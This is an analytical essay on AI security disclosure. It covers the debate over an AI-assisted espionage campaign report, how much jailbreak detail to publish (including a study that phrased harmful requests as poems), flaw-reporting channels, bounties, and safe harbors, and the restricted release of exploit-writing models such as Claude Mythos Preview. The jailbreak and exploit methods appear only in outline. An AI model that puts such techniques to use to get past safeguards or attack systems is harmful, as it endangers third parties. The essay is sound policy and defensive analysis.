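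In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic's report contained nothing defenders could act on. He thought existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes another specialist, djnn, who expected the report to include domain names, digital fingerprints of files and the names of the attackers' tools. The article also points out that the security company Volexity had included indicators in its own report on AI-assisted hackers a month earlier. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without such traces, organisations can't determine whether the same group attacked them too.

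Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. "Within private circles, we are sharing," he told CyberScoop. Anthropic did not want to give the indicators to the general public.

This answers the charge that Anthropic told defenders nothing, but it does not fully justify keeping the indicators private. Attackers already know their own servers' addresses, so they would learn little about how to attack from a published list. They may learn which servers defenders have found and move to others, but the group probably knew by November that Anthropic had banned its accounts. Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude. An organisation that the group attacked from the same servers with other software might not have received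 a warning, and without an agreement with Anthropic it could not check for itself.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, praised Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted more detail, including prompts and code samples. These are riskier to publish because other attackers could reuse them. She also wanted to know which tasks the AI had actually sped up and how often people had to step in. Anthropic could have given more figures on both without publishing any prompts.

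Missing detail also makes it harder to settle disputes about a company's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the story, since its report recommends AI, including Claude, for defence. But the lack of confirmation in the first few days is weak evidence against the company. SC Media noted that victims may need to finish their investigations before commenting, and that governments must coordinate before publicly blaming anyone.

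### How much detail readers need

People who want researchers to publish operational details argue that others need them to fix weaknesses and check claims. Fixing a weakness seldom requires publishing them, because researchers can privately send the developer what it needs, and anyone else affected can often write their own tests from a description of the method.

Lent and colleagues make a broader case for releasing code. They repeat the old argument from computer security that secrecy is poor protection, and add that code saves busy defenders the time of rebuilding an attack. They also cite a finding that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure. But if attackers are that fast, published code will also help the slower ones.

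*Involuntary In-Context Learning* also argues that concealing its method would give little protection because anyone with ordinary access to the model can carry out the attack. This argument confuses how easy an attack is to perform with how easy it is to discover. If experts needed months to find an attack that others could copy in a minute, printing it would add many attackers.

The verse study offers some support for the opposite view, that a conceptual account is enough for most readers. Newspapers and technology sites could explain the weakness without the poems, and some coverage, such as Landymore's *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*, reported on the decision to withhold them. Other researchers didn't need the originals either. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) took up the idea in Portuguese the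 following month.

According to TechPlugged's *Study shows poetic prompts can jailbreak major AI chatbots*, the researchers considered their poems too dangerous to release but said that writing similar ones was "probably easier than one might think". If so, withholding the poems gave little protection, because attackers could write their own using the idea in the paper's title. Redaction helps more when a prompt's wording is hard to recreate.

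Readers can check some of the paper's results without seeing the poems. Its abstract reports success rates up to 18 times higher than for ordinary requests, while its introduction gives a figure of up to three times. The printed rates for each model show that the larger figure is correct. Readers can't check whether the poems asked for the same things as the prose requests, or whether the judges marked the replies fairly. The team had five people label 600 replies, but an outsider would need the poems and replies to verify the result.

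Most readers can therefore do without operational detail if they have an outline of the method and full success rates, but a few independent people need to see everything. "Available on request" is a poor way to give them access, because the researcher whose work is being checked decides who qualifies and may change jobs or stop answering email. Even public promises are not always kept. Lent and colleagues found that 36% of the 80 papers they examined had no usable code, in some cases because the link was broken or led to an empty page. The biologists who gave their restricted data to IBBIS in 2025 arranged for a committee and permanent funding. Under the USENIX rules, only the assigned reviewers may see material submitted in confidence, and only to evaluate the paper. If the conference kept that material and let qualified researchers apply for it later, they could check a disputed result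 without relying on its authors.

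## Channels for reporting flaws in AI models, 2024 to 2026

Researchers who bypass a model's safeguards seldom mention telling its developer, and many would not know whom to tell. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre said that people who find a flaw in an AI system usually tell nobody, email a single company, or post the flaw on social media before anyone else can claim it. People who find ordinary software flaws have better options, because most large software companies offer a reporting platform, legal protection and a reward. Google paid $12 million in such rewards in one year.

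### Why software disclosure fits models poorly

A vendor can usually confirm a software flaw by opening the researcher's file and watching the program crash, but a language model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. If a jailbreak works in 10% of tries, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of never seeing it work, and would need 44 tries to bring that chance below 1%. Developers can therefore easily dismiss a real flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that five excluded some AI flaws because they were hard to reproduce. Meta, for example, wrote that the flaws it excluded "cannot consistently be reproduced".

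The same flaw can also affect many companies. CERT/CC's parent institute at Carnegie Mellon University decided in the summer of 2023 that AI needed its own incident response team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the team, explains in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that a person who notices a fault in one model is not checking whether other developers' models, or the products built on them, have the same weakness, so someone else has to check them all.

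Repairs are often partial. A developer can train a model to refuse the reported prompts or adjust a filter to catch them, but a variation may still get through. An attack that worked in 40% of tries might work in 3% after the repair, and it is unclear whether that is low enough to end an embargo. OpenAI's policy excluded some flaws because they "cannot be fixed directly".

Even naming a model flaw is difficult, because a CVE identifier normally refers to a fault in particular versions of a product, whereas a weakness in how models learn may be present in thousands of products. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, a CERT/CC paper, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) used a thought experiment to explore what would change if machine-learning flaws had identifiers. In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) discuss a flaw that had no CVE number, although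 CERT/CC had published a warning about it. Companies that track flaws by number could easily have missed it.

Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the 264 companies had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Companies that did were most willing to accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
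|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model by questioning it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection, where an attacker slips instructions into what a model reads | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up facts | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern makes commercial sense because the flaws at the top of the table harm the company or its customers, while a jailbreak mostly endangers other people. Google's policy excluded jailbreaks partly because each one affects only "a user's own session". That reasoning holds if the jailbreak only produces rude text, but not if the user wants help attacking someone else.

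### Safe harbor and what the law leaves open

Researchers often have to break a company's rules to find flaws in its hosted models. Terms of service typically prohibit attempts to get dangerous output, whatever the purpose, and companies can enforce them by closing accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work, and replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars. The paper's evidence came partly from conversations with colleagues, so it probably includes little from people who were too worried to start such research.

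Two US laws add to the uncertainty:

- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses a computer without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. It is hard to say how this applies to a person who has a valid account but types requests that the company forbids.
- Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets a company sue someone who gets round technical measures that control access to copyrighted work. Software security researchers found this such an obstacle that they asked for an exemption, and a later petition requested one for studying bias in generative AI.

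When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure policy, and would waive any terms of service that prohibited their tests. Under the technical safe harbor, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would offer an open appeals process if it did. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

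Attackers could claim to be researchers, so the proposal would base protection on what people did, which a court could examine afterwards, rather than on the intentions they claimed. This works well for the legal promise, which doesn't help anyone get past a safeguard, but less well for the technical promise, because an attacker whose account stays open can keep trying. The proposal therefore suggests that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers, give them access and take responsibility for any misuse.

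A company can promise not to sue researchers, but they could still be prosecuted. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy defines such research as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include testing whether a chatbot is biased or gives dangerous advice. The department can also change the policy more easily than Congress can change a law.

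OpenAI saw an early draft of the 2024 proposal and extended its protection to academic research on model safety, though the limits remained unclear. Meta and Anthropic then offered safe harbors for security research but reserved the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith. By 2025, according to Piao and colleagues, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws included some form of safe harbor, compared with 18% of those that did not. However, a safe harbor may not cover jailbreaks if the same policy excludes them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) warn in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers may therefore not feel safe reporting them.

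### The 2025 plan for shared reporting

Legal protection makes it safer for researchers to report a flaw, but they still need to know what to write and where to send it. In 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors from universities, companies and civil society groups set out a fuller plan. Longpre and Appel summarise its four parts in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

The first is a standard flaw report. It identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy that the model's behaviour violates. If the flaw lies in the model's replies, the report should also estimate how often the bad reply appears, because the same attack can produce different results. For example, an engineer who knows that an attack worked in 12 of 100 tries won't stop testing after five failures.

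The second part is a checklist for researchers on testing in good faith. In the third part, developers would run broad reporting programmes that cover safety as well as security, with published rules and a promise not to sue people who follow them. Researchers could report anonymously and stay in contact while the developer fixed the flaw, which is hard to do by ordinary email.

The last part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to everyone who needs it. Recipients might include the model's developer, companies that build products on the model, websites that host copies of it and, after a delay, the public. The center would set the delay and handle requests to extend it.

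Sending a report to a dozen companies also creates a dozen places where it could leak. Google's Project Zero stopped sharing its reports with third parties partly for this reason. The case for sharing is stronger when the flaw transfers easily to other companies' models, because an attacker who learns of it from one company's fix can immediately try it on the others. When someone has found a flaw in only one model, the center could reasonably start by sending the report to that model's developer and a few trusted testers.

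### What five companies accept

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the nonprofit MATS, and Gleave, who leads the testing organisation FAR.AI, compared the main developers' channels for reporting flaws. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. In the table, "weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company | Jailbreaks it accepts | Payment | Secrecy | Who judges severity |
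|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weapons-related, from approved applicants | Bounty | A non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, replies, findings and communications | OpenAI, by an unpublished standard |
| Anthropic, weapons programme | Weapons-related, from approved applicants | Bounty | No disclosure without consent, even after a repair | Anthropic, by an unpublished standard |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cyber-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, from anyone | None | No agreement, but the finder coordinates the publication date with Anthropic | Anthropic, which has helped publish a severity scale |
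| Google | None in its vulnerability programme, but users can flag a reply inside the product | None | Not applicable | Google, without acknowledging the report |
| Meta | None | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | None in its bounty programme, but it gives an email address for problems with models | None | Not applicable | SpaceXAI |

Once companies accept AI flaws, they generally pay at least as much for them as for other flaws. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes that published rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for ordinary flaws of similar severity, nine usually paid more and four paid less. The bigger obstacle for someone with a jailbreak is getting a company to accept it.

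Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right, since a developer may be able to block one class in days even if the general weakness takes years to solve. Slow repair is a reason not to promise a deadline, but it doesn't justify leaving researchers with no way to describe the attack.

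When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools, they could mark a reply as unsafe or report it as illegal, but neither option let them explain the method they had used to get it. Google's engineers would see that the model had given a bad answer but might never learn that the same method worked on hundreds of other questions.

A better argument for excluding most jailbreaks is that a company might receive too many reports. The 2024 OLMo contest paid $50 for each jailbreak, and participants produced so many that the panel stopped paying for them within a day. A company could avoid this by accepting only universal jailbreaks or those that produce seriously dangerous replies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties have roughly these limits.

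In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to SpaceXAI's email address about a universal jailbreak, enclosing redacted evidence of very harmful replies, and received only an automated response. His experience shows that a reporting channel can exist without being much use to someone with an urgent warning, though one email is not enough to judge how the company treats reports in general.

### How much secrecy a weapons jailbreak needs

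Anthropic's two programmes for reporting jailbreaks have different rules. To report a weapons-related jailbreak, a person must be accepted into the programme, sign an agreement and keep the finding confidential unless Anthropic consents to disclosure. Someone who finds a cyber-related jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 can report it without an agreement, tell other affected companies and eventually publish it, but is not paid.

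Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects outside pressure more than the severity of the risk. Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the US government reportedly had the company suspend access to Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak, so it urgently needed to show that it handled such reports well. The timing fits this explanation, but differences between the two subjects could also justify different rules. Companies can often repair their software after learning how an attack works, but nobody can change the human body to resist a weapon that a chatbot has revealed how to make.

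Three problems favor keeping weapons-related jailbreaks secret for a long time, and a 90-day delay before publication would not solve any of them. First, the evidence may be dangerous, since the most convincing proof that the attack works is a set of harmful replies. Second, a variation of the attack may still work after the developer announces a fix. Third, other developers may not have fixed their models, and nobody can fix copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

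Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this and would let agreements keep full prompts and harmful replies secret permanently. They object that the current terms also restrict general accounts of flaws the developer has fixed, and make no clear exception for warning governments or other developers. The case for secrecy seems weak on the last point. If a universal jailbreak works on three companies' models, and an agreement with one company leaves the finder unsure whether she may tell the other two, the agreement protects that company's reputation more clearly than it protects the public.

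General accounts are harder to judge. Saying that "a weapons-related jailbreak worked in May and the company fixed it in June" gives an attacker very little, but naming the method could reveal nearly everything an attacker needs if the idea is easy to apply. Researchers who wrote harmful requests in verse said their method was easy to apply. No single rule about "high-level" descriptions will suit both cases, so someone without a stake in the company's reputation should probably review the wording.

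Open-ended secrecy may also discourage skilled people from taking part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote online comments on OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, including one from a person interested in the area who thought signing an agreement was "a lot to ask". A few comments are too little evidence to estimate how many good testers stay away, but anyone who refuses to sign has no safe way to report a weapons-related jailbreak to either company and may post it publicly instead.

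### The case for an independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also complain that, when assessing reports, a developer that advertises how well its safeguards resist attack has a reason to call a successful attack minor. They add that it may worry that a written record of a risk will help someone sue it later. They mention that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, and later retreated from that position. This shows that liability matters to OpenAI, but not that fear of lawsuits explains any unanswered report. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) had similarly warned that without settled rules for disclosure, organisations may prefer not to look for flaws in their own AI systems.

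They propose four changes that developers could make immediately:

- narrower secrecy agreements, with exceptions for governments and other affected developers
- a published standard for judging severity, ideally with appeals to an independent expert
- reporting channels that stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm
- regular sharing between developers of jailbreak data and ways to block the attacks.

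In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse that would check who researchers are, receive their reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish and pay them a bounty from a fund supported by developers. It would also publish, for each model, the number of jailbreaks reported, their severity and how long the developer took to fix them.

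The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment in the summer of 2026, although Google DeepMind, unlike the other two, had no proper route for reporting jailbreaks. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. The grades cover much more than reporting, so customers can't use them to find out which company fixes flaws fastest.

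Published repair times could also be misleading. A company that carefully tests each repair may look slower than one that blocks only the exact prompt in the report and closes the case. The clearinghouse could retest the model with variations of the attack before recording a flaw as fixed.

Much of the essay rests on its authors' experience. Gleave says that even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, gets uneven results. He says companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables and don't guarantee action. He knows things few outsiders do through FAR.AI's work with these companies, but the essay gives only one side of the disputes. An organisation like his might also gain work from a clearinghouse that hired outside specialists. The terms quoted in the essay are stronger evidence than its accounts of how companies behaved, because anyone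 can check them against the programmes' own rules.

### FLARE-AI

In June 2026, several people who had worked on the 2025 plan presented a tool for carrying out part of it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, first compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and AI incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, and had security researchers use early versions of the tool to report real flaws they had found.

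They identified five design problems:

- **Finding the right channel.** Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's or Anthropic's reporting routes, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously.
- **Knowing what counts.** Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme. The systems also classify harms in ways that do not match.
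- **Collecting useful information.** One OpenAI form has seven fields, while a form from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, has 53. Developers need to know the model's version, settings and location of use, and whether the person reached it through a website or another company's product. Most forms request only the model's name or leave a blank space for the rest.
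- **Passing reports on.** Eight systems have some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but there is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.
- **Handling illegal material.** Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime even for someone who wants to report them. Only one of the 12 systems gave guidance on this.

Nine of the 12 systems allow some form of public disclosure, which looks more encouraging than Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account. This is because the comparison covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's general reporting channels, not their secret bounties for weapons-related flaws. A researcher can therefore face quite different rules at the same company depending on what she has found.

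Suppose she discovers a jailbreak that works on chatbots from three developers. With FLARE-AI, her report would travel as follows:

1. She answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the site directs her to the proper authorities and does not accept the material.
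2. She names the affected systems and describes the flaw. Only six fields are compulsory, and she can fill in up to 30. The form leaves out questions that do not apply to her case and shows links to the developers' policies that the flaw may violate.
3. The site produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. By default, it does not keep a copy.
4. It suggests recipients based on her answers, such as the three developers, CERT/CC and an incident database. She can remove any of them, or download the report and send it herself.
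5. If she chooses CERT/CC, the report enters VINCE, its platform for coordinating with vendors. Specialists there and on the AI incident response team review it and, if the flaw warrants it, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also publish a warning and issue a CVE identifier.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the public demonstration of a site for reporting AI flaws on 1 July. Only a few organisations had by then agreed to receive reports directly. For the others, the site produces a report and a list of places to send it, so a person reporting a flaw would probably still have to send some copies herself. The site could still save time, because Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate that notifying a dozen organisations through separate forms can take a day or more.

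A developer that receives a report through FLARE-AI doesn't have to reply, fix the model or let the finder publish. FLARE-AI doesn't judge severity or pay anyone, so it provides only part of the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. If it makes reporting much easier, developers could receive more weak reports along with the useful ones, and someone would have to sort them.

Longpre and colleagues say they have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. Most of the experts they consulted came from North America and Europe. Longpre and colleagues also warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not storing reports, but it can't control how securely each recipient stores its copy.

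### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Developers can also warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged an agreement that lets members share information about jailbreaks and how to block them. If Anthropic learned through its weapons bounty that an attack also worked on a competitor's model, it could share the attack under this agreement, even though the person who found it had promised not to disclose it.

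The public doesn't know how often that happens. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Members could do so without revealing any attack, for example by reporting each year how many warnings they sent, how many led another company to change its safeguards, and how long that took. Without such figures, a researcher who has told one member about a flaw cannot assume that the others know. The agreement also doesn't help a developer outside the Forum unless a member contacts it separately.

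## Restricted release of models that find software vulnerabilities, 2026

The agreements and reporting forms for jailbreaks cover weaknesses in AI models. In 2026, AI models also became very good at finding weaknesses in other software. Such models are dual-use in an unusually direct way, because their users can produce adversarial knowledge that nobody has published. Developers therefore had to decide who could use the models, as well as whom to tell about each flaw.

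### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic worried most about what Claude Mythos Preview could do with a flaw after finding it. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn flaws into exploits and combine those into complete attacks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws that Mozilla had already repaired in Firefox. Opus 4.6 produced two working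 exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so these exploits alone could not have taken over an ordinary user's computer.

Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who can use a discovery but could not have made it themselves. A model that both finds the flaw and writes the exploit greatly enlarges that group.

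Carlini and colleagues expect models that find software vulnerabilities to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated testing tools did. They think attackers could gain more at first if developers release the models carelessly. Anthropic's programme for sharing its model, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start.

### Who could use the model

Anthropic's launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use Mythos Preview to examine their own code and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model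 and $125 per million it produced. It gave a further $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group and published a 244-page model card for everyone else. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model it was not selling.

At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Tech Brew, Anthropic said partners had asked for these terms. In May, Anthropic began letting them share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers or the public, provided they followed normal disclosure rules (Quartz, 2026). The old terms made little sense for flaws in open-source components, which many organisations outside the programme also use.

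Anthropic then widened access in stages. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have a successor model scan their code. This is structured access in Shevlane's sense, because customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't send the model their own requests, such as for an exploit.

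CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes three levels of access that Anthropic introduced on 6 October:

- The Defense tier covers work such as analysing malicious software. Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply.
- The Red Team tier adds authorised attacks on systems. Only organisations can apply.
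- The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions. It is for a small group of organisations that test safety-critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic vets each of them together with the US government. Glasswing members move into this tier.

A developer can also release a model widely and restrict only its cyber abilities. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which blocks cyber requests that could serve either attack or defence. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of an earlier model, according to Gold's CNN report, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*.

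Restricting Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing also kept everyone else from using it for harmless work, such as planning a lesson or analysing a contract. Users of Fable 5 and Astra can do such work, but the public then depends on safeguards that a jailbreak might defeat.

### From discovery to publication

One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge a certificate, the digital document that a browser checks to confirm that a website is genuine. The attacker could then have set up a copy of a bank's website that looked genuine to visitors.

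Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how much the public can see as such a finding moves towards publication.

| Stage | What happens | What Anthropic's public ledger shows |
|---|---|---|
| Human checking | One of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, rates its severity and writes a report | A hash of the finding, and a date |
| Report | The maintainer receives the report in private | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
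| Embargo | The maintainer writes and releases a patch | The same |
| Publication | The disclosure period ends | The project, the type of flaw and usually Anthropic's analysis, with the original document behind the hash |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says that reports state when AI found the flaw and include a suggested patch where possible. Before sending many reports to one project, Anthropic tries to agree with its maintainers on a pace they can sustain.

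The maintainers of wolfSSL had patched the certificate flaw by 22 May. That day, an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the flaw's identifier, CVE-2026-5194, and described what an attacker could have done with it. Users were still installing the patch, and Anthropic held back its full technical analysis for some weeks more.

### What a hash proves

Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of several withheld findings on 7 April, and by 2 November its ledger had 7,349 entries. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can recover the document from the string or find two documents that share a string.

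The library's tester could use a hash to prove in June that she already knew about the filter's weakness in March. She writes a full account in March but publishes only its hash. Once the staff have repaired the filter, she publishes the account, and anyone can run it through the same function. If the result matches the hash she published, she must have written the account by March, because she could not have composed a different one later that produced the same hash. The function Anthropic used in April has 2^224 possible outputs, a 68-digit number, which is too many for her to find a match by trial and error.

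A hash protects a secret only if the document is hard to guess. If the tester had hashed just the sentence "Staff update the list on Sunday", an attacker could hash the same sentence with each day of the week and see which string matched. Anthropic's documents contain a long description, the steps for reproducing the flaw and a digital fingerprint of the file that triggers it, so they are impractical to guess.

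Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash proves nothing about a document's contents, and the document could even be empty. Outsiders can confirm that a flaw is real only after Anthropic publishes the details. The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence than the hashes, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared online. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before publishing it, the ledger keeps the hash and marks it as withdrawn, so outsiders can count such cases but can't learn what they were.

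### Thousands of findings, hundreds of patches

Anthropic (2026) gives running totals on its dashboard for the open-source software it scans itself. "Disclosed" there means Anthropic has told the maintainer, not the public. The May figures below come from The Decoder.

| Findings by Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
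| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without the firms' check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they had reviewed by November, including flaws that someone had already reported and ones the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Claude's judgement of severity is less reliable. In April, reviewers agreed exactly with its rating for 89% of 198 findings. But by May, only 62% of 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical had turned out to be real and at least high in severity.

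Anthropic said in April that contractors were checking every report before it went out. By May, it was sending some findings unchecked at maintainers' request. By November, 63% of all reports had gone out without the contractors' check, including some for which maintainers had not requested this. Human checking is slow, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the flaws it has confirmed. But skipping the check leaves maintainers to weed out false alarms.

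Only 12% of the reported flaws had a known patch by November, partly because many had been reported recently. But even if all 629 known patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 flaws would still have had no known patch 164 days later. The true number of unpatched flaws may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals and doesn't notice every patch.

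Companies in Project Glasswing used paid staff to repair their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. CNA reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners, and there is no public record to check it against. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

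Volunteer maintainers have a harder time. Several told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Severe flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. Maintainers were also receiving many poor reports that other people had written with AI.

In 2026, GNOME, a project that makes a free desktop for Linux computers, relied on one person to track its security reports. Michael Catanzaro had done the job since 2020. In Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* (2026), he said that reports written without AI had become moderately unusual. He called the work "largely a secretarial duty" and planned to stop taking new reports on 1 November.

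### Does a 90-day embargo still fit?

An embargo protects users only while few other people know about the flaw. Security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that AI has made it much less likely that so few people will know. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, he recalls reporting a serious flaw in an online shop and learning that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. In another case, a researcher agreed a five-day embargo with the companies and projects that distribute Linux, but others independently found and published the same kind of flaw within hours.

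These cases are striking, but they don't measure how often people find the same flaw. They do fit the experience of Google's Project Zero. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year.

In the invented example of Project Zero's deadlines, someone else had a 0.2% chance per day of finding a flaw, or about 16% over 90 days. If AI raised the daily chance to 2%, the total would be 84% over 90 days and 45% over 30. A shorter embargo would then help a great deal if the maintainer could finish the patch in time.

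GNOME, Google and Anthropic had all used 90 days as their standard. In 2026, each announced a change, and the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, adopted the strictest rule.

| Organisation | New rule | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Immediate publication of reports that appear to come from AI | By July 2026 |
| GNOME | 30 days | Flaws reported from 1 August 2026 |
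| Anthropic | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | Flaws reported from 1 January 2027 |
| Google's Project Zero | Publication after a fixed period, whether or not there is a patch | 90 days from November 2026, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 |

The kernel's rule is based on the idea that attackers probably already know about any flaw an AI model can find. Catanzaro thinks the rule is too harsh on maintainers, who might rush a repair. The idea is also too broad while only vetted users can use the strongest models, because attackers may not yet be able to find every flaw those models find.

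Google and Anthropic disagree about whether to delay publishing full technical details after a patch. Anthropic will normally wait 30 days so that users can install the update. Google's Project Zero has abolished its own 30-day wait because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost at once, and it thinks the delay gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anand turned one patch into an exploit in 30 minutes with a language model, which supports Project Zero's claim about speed. But withholding the details may still slow down less skilled attackers, who would otherwise copy a published exploit.

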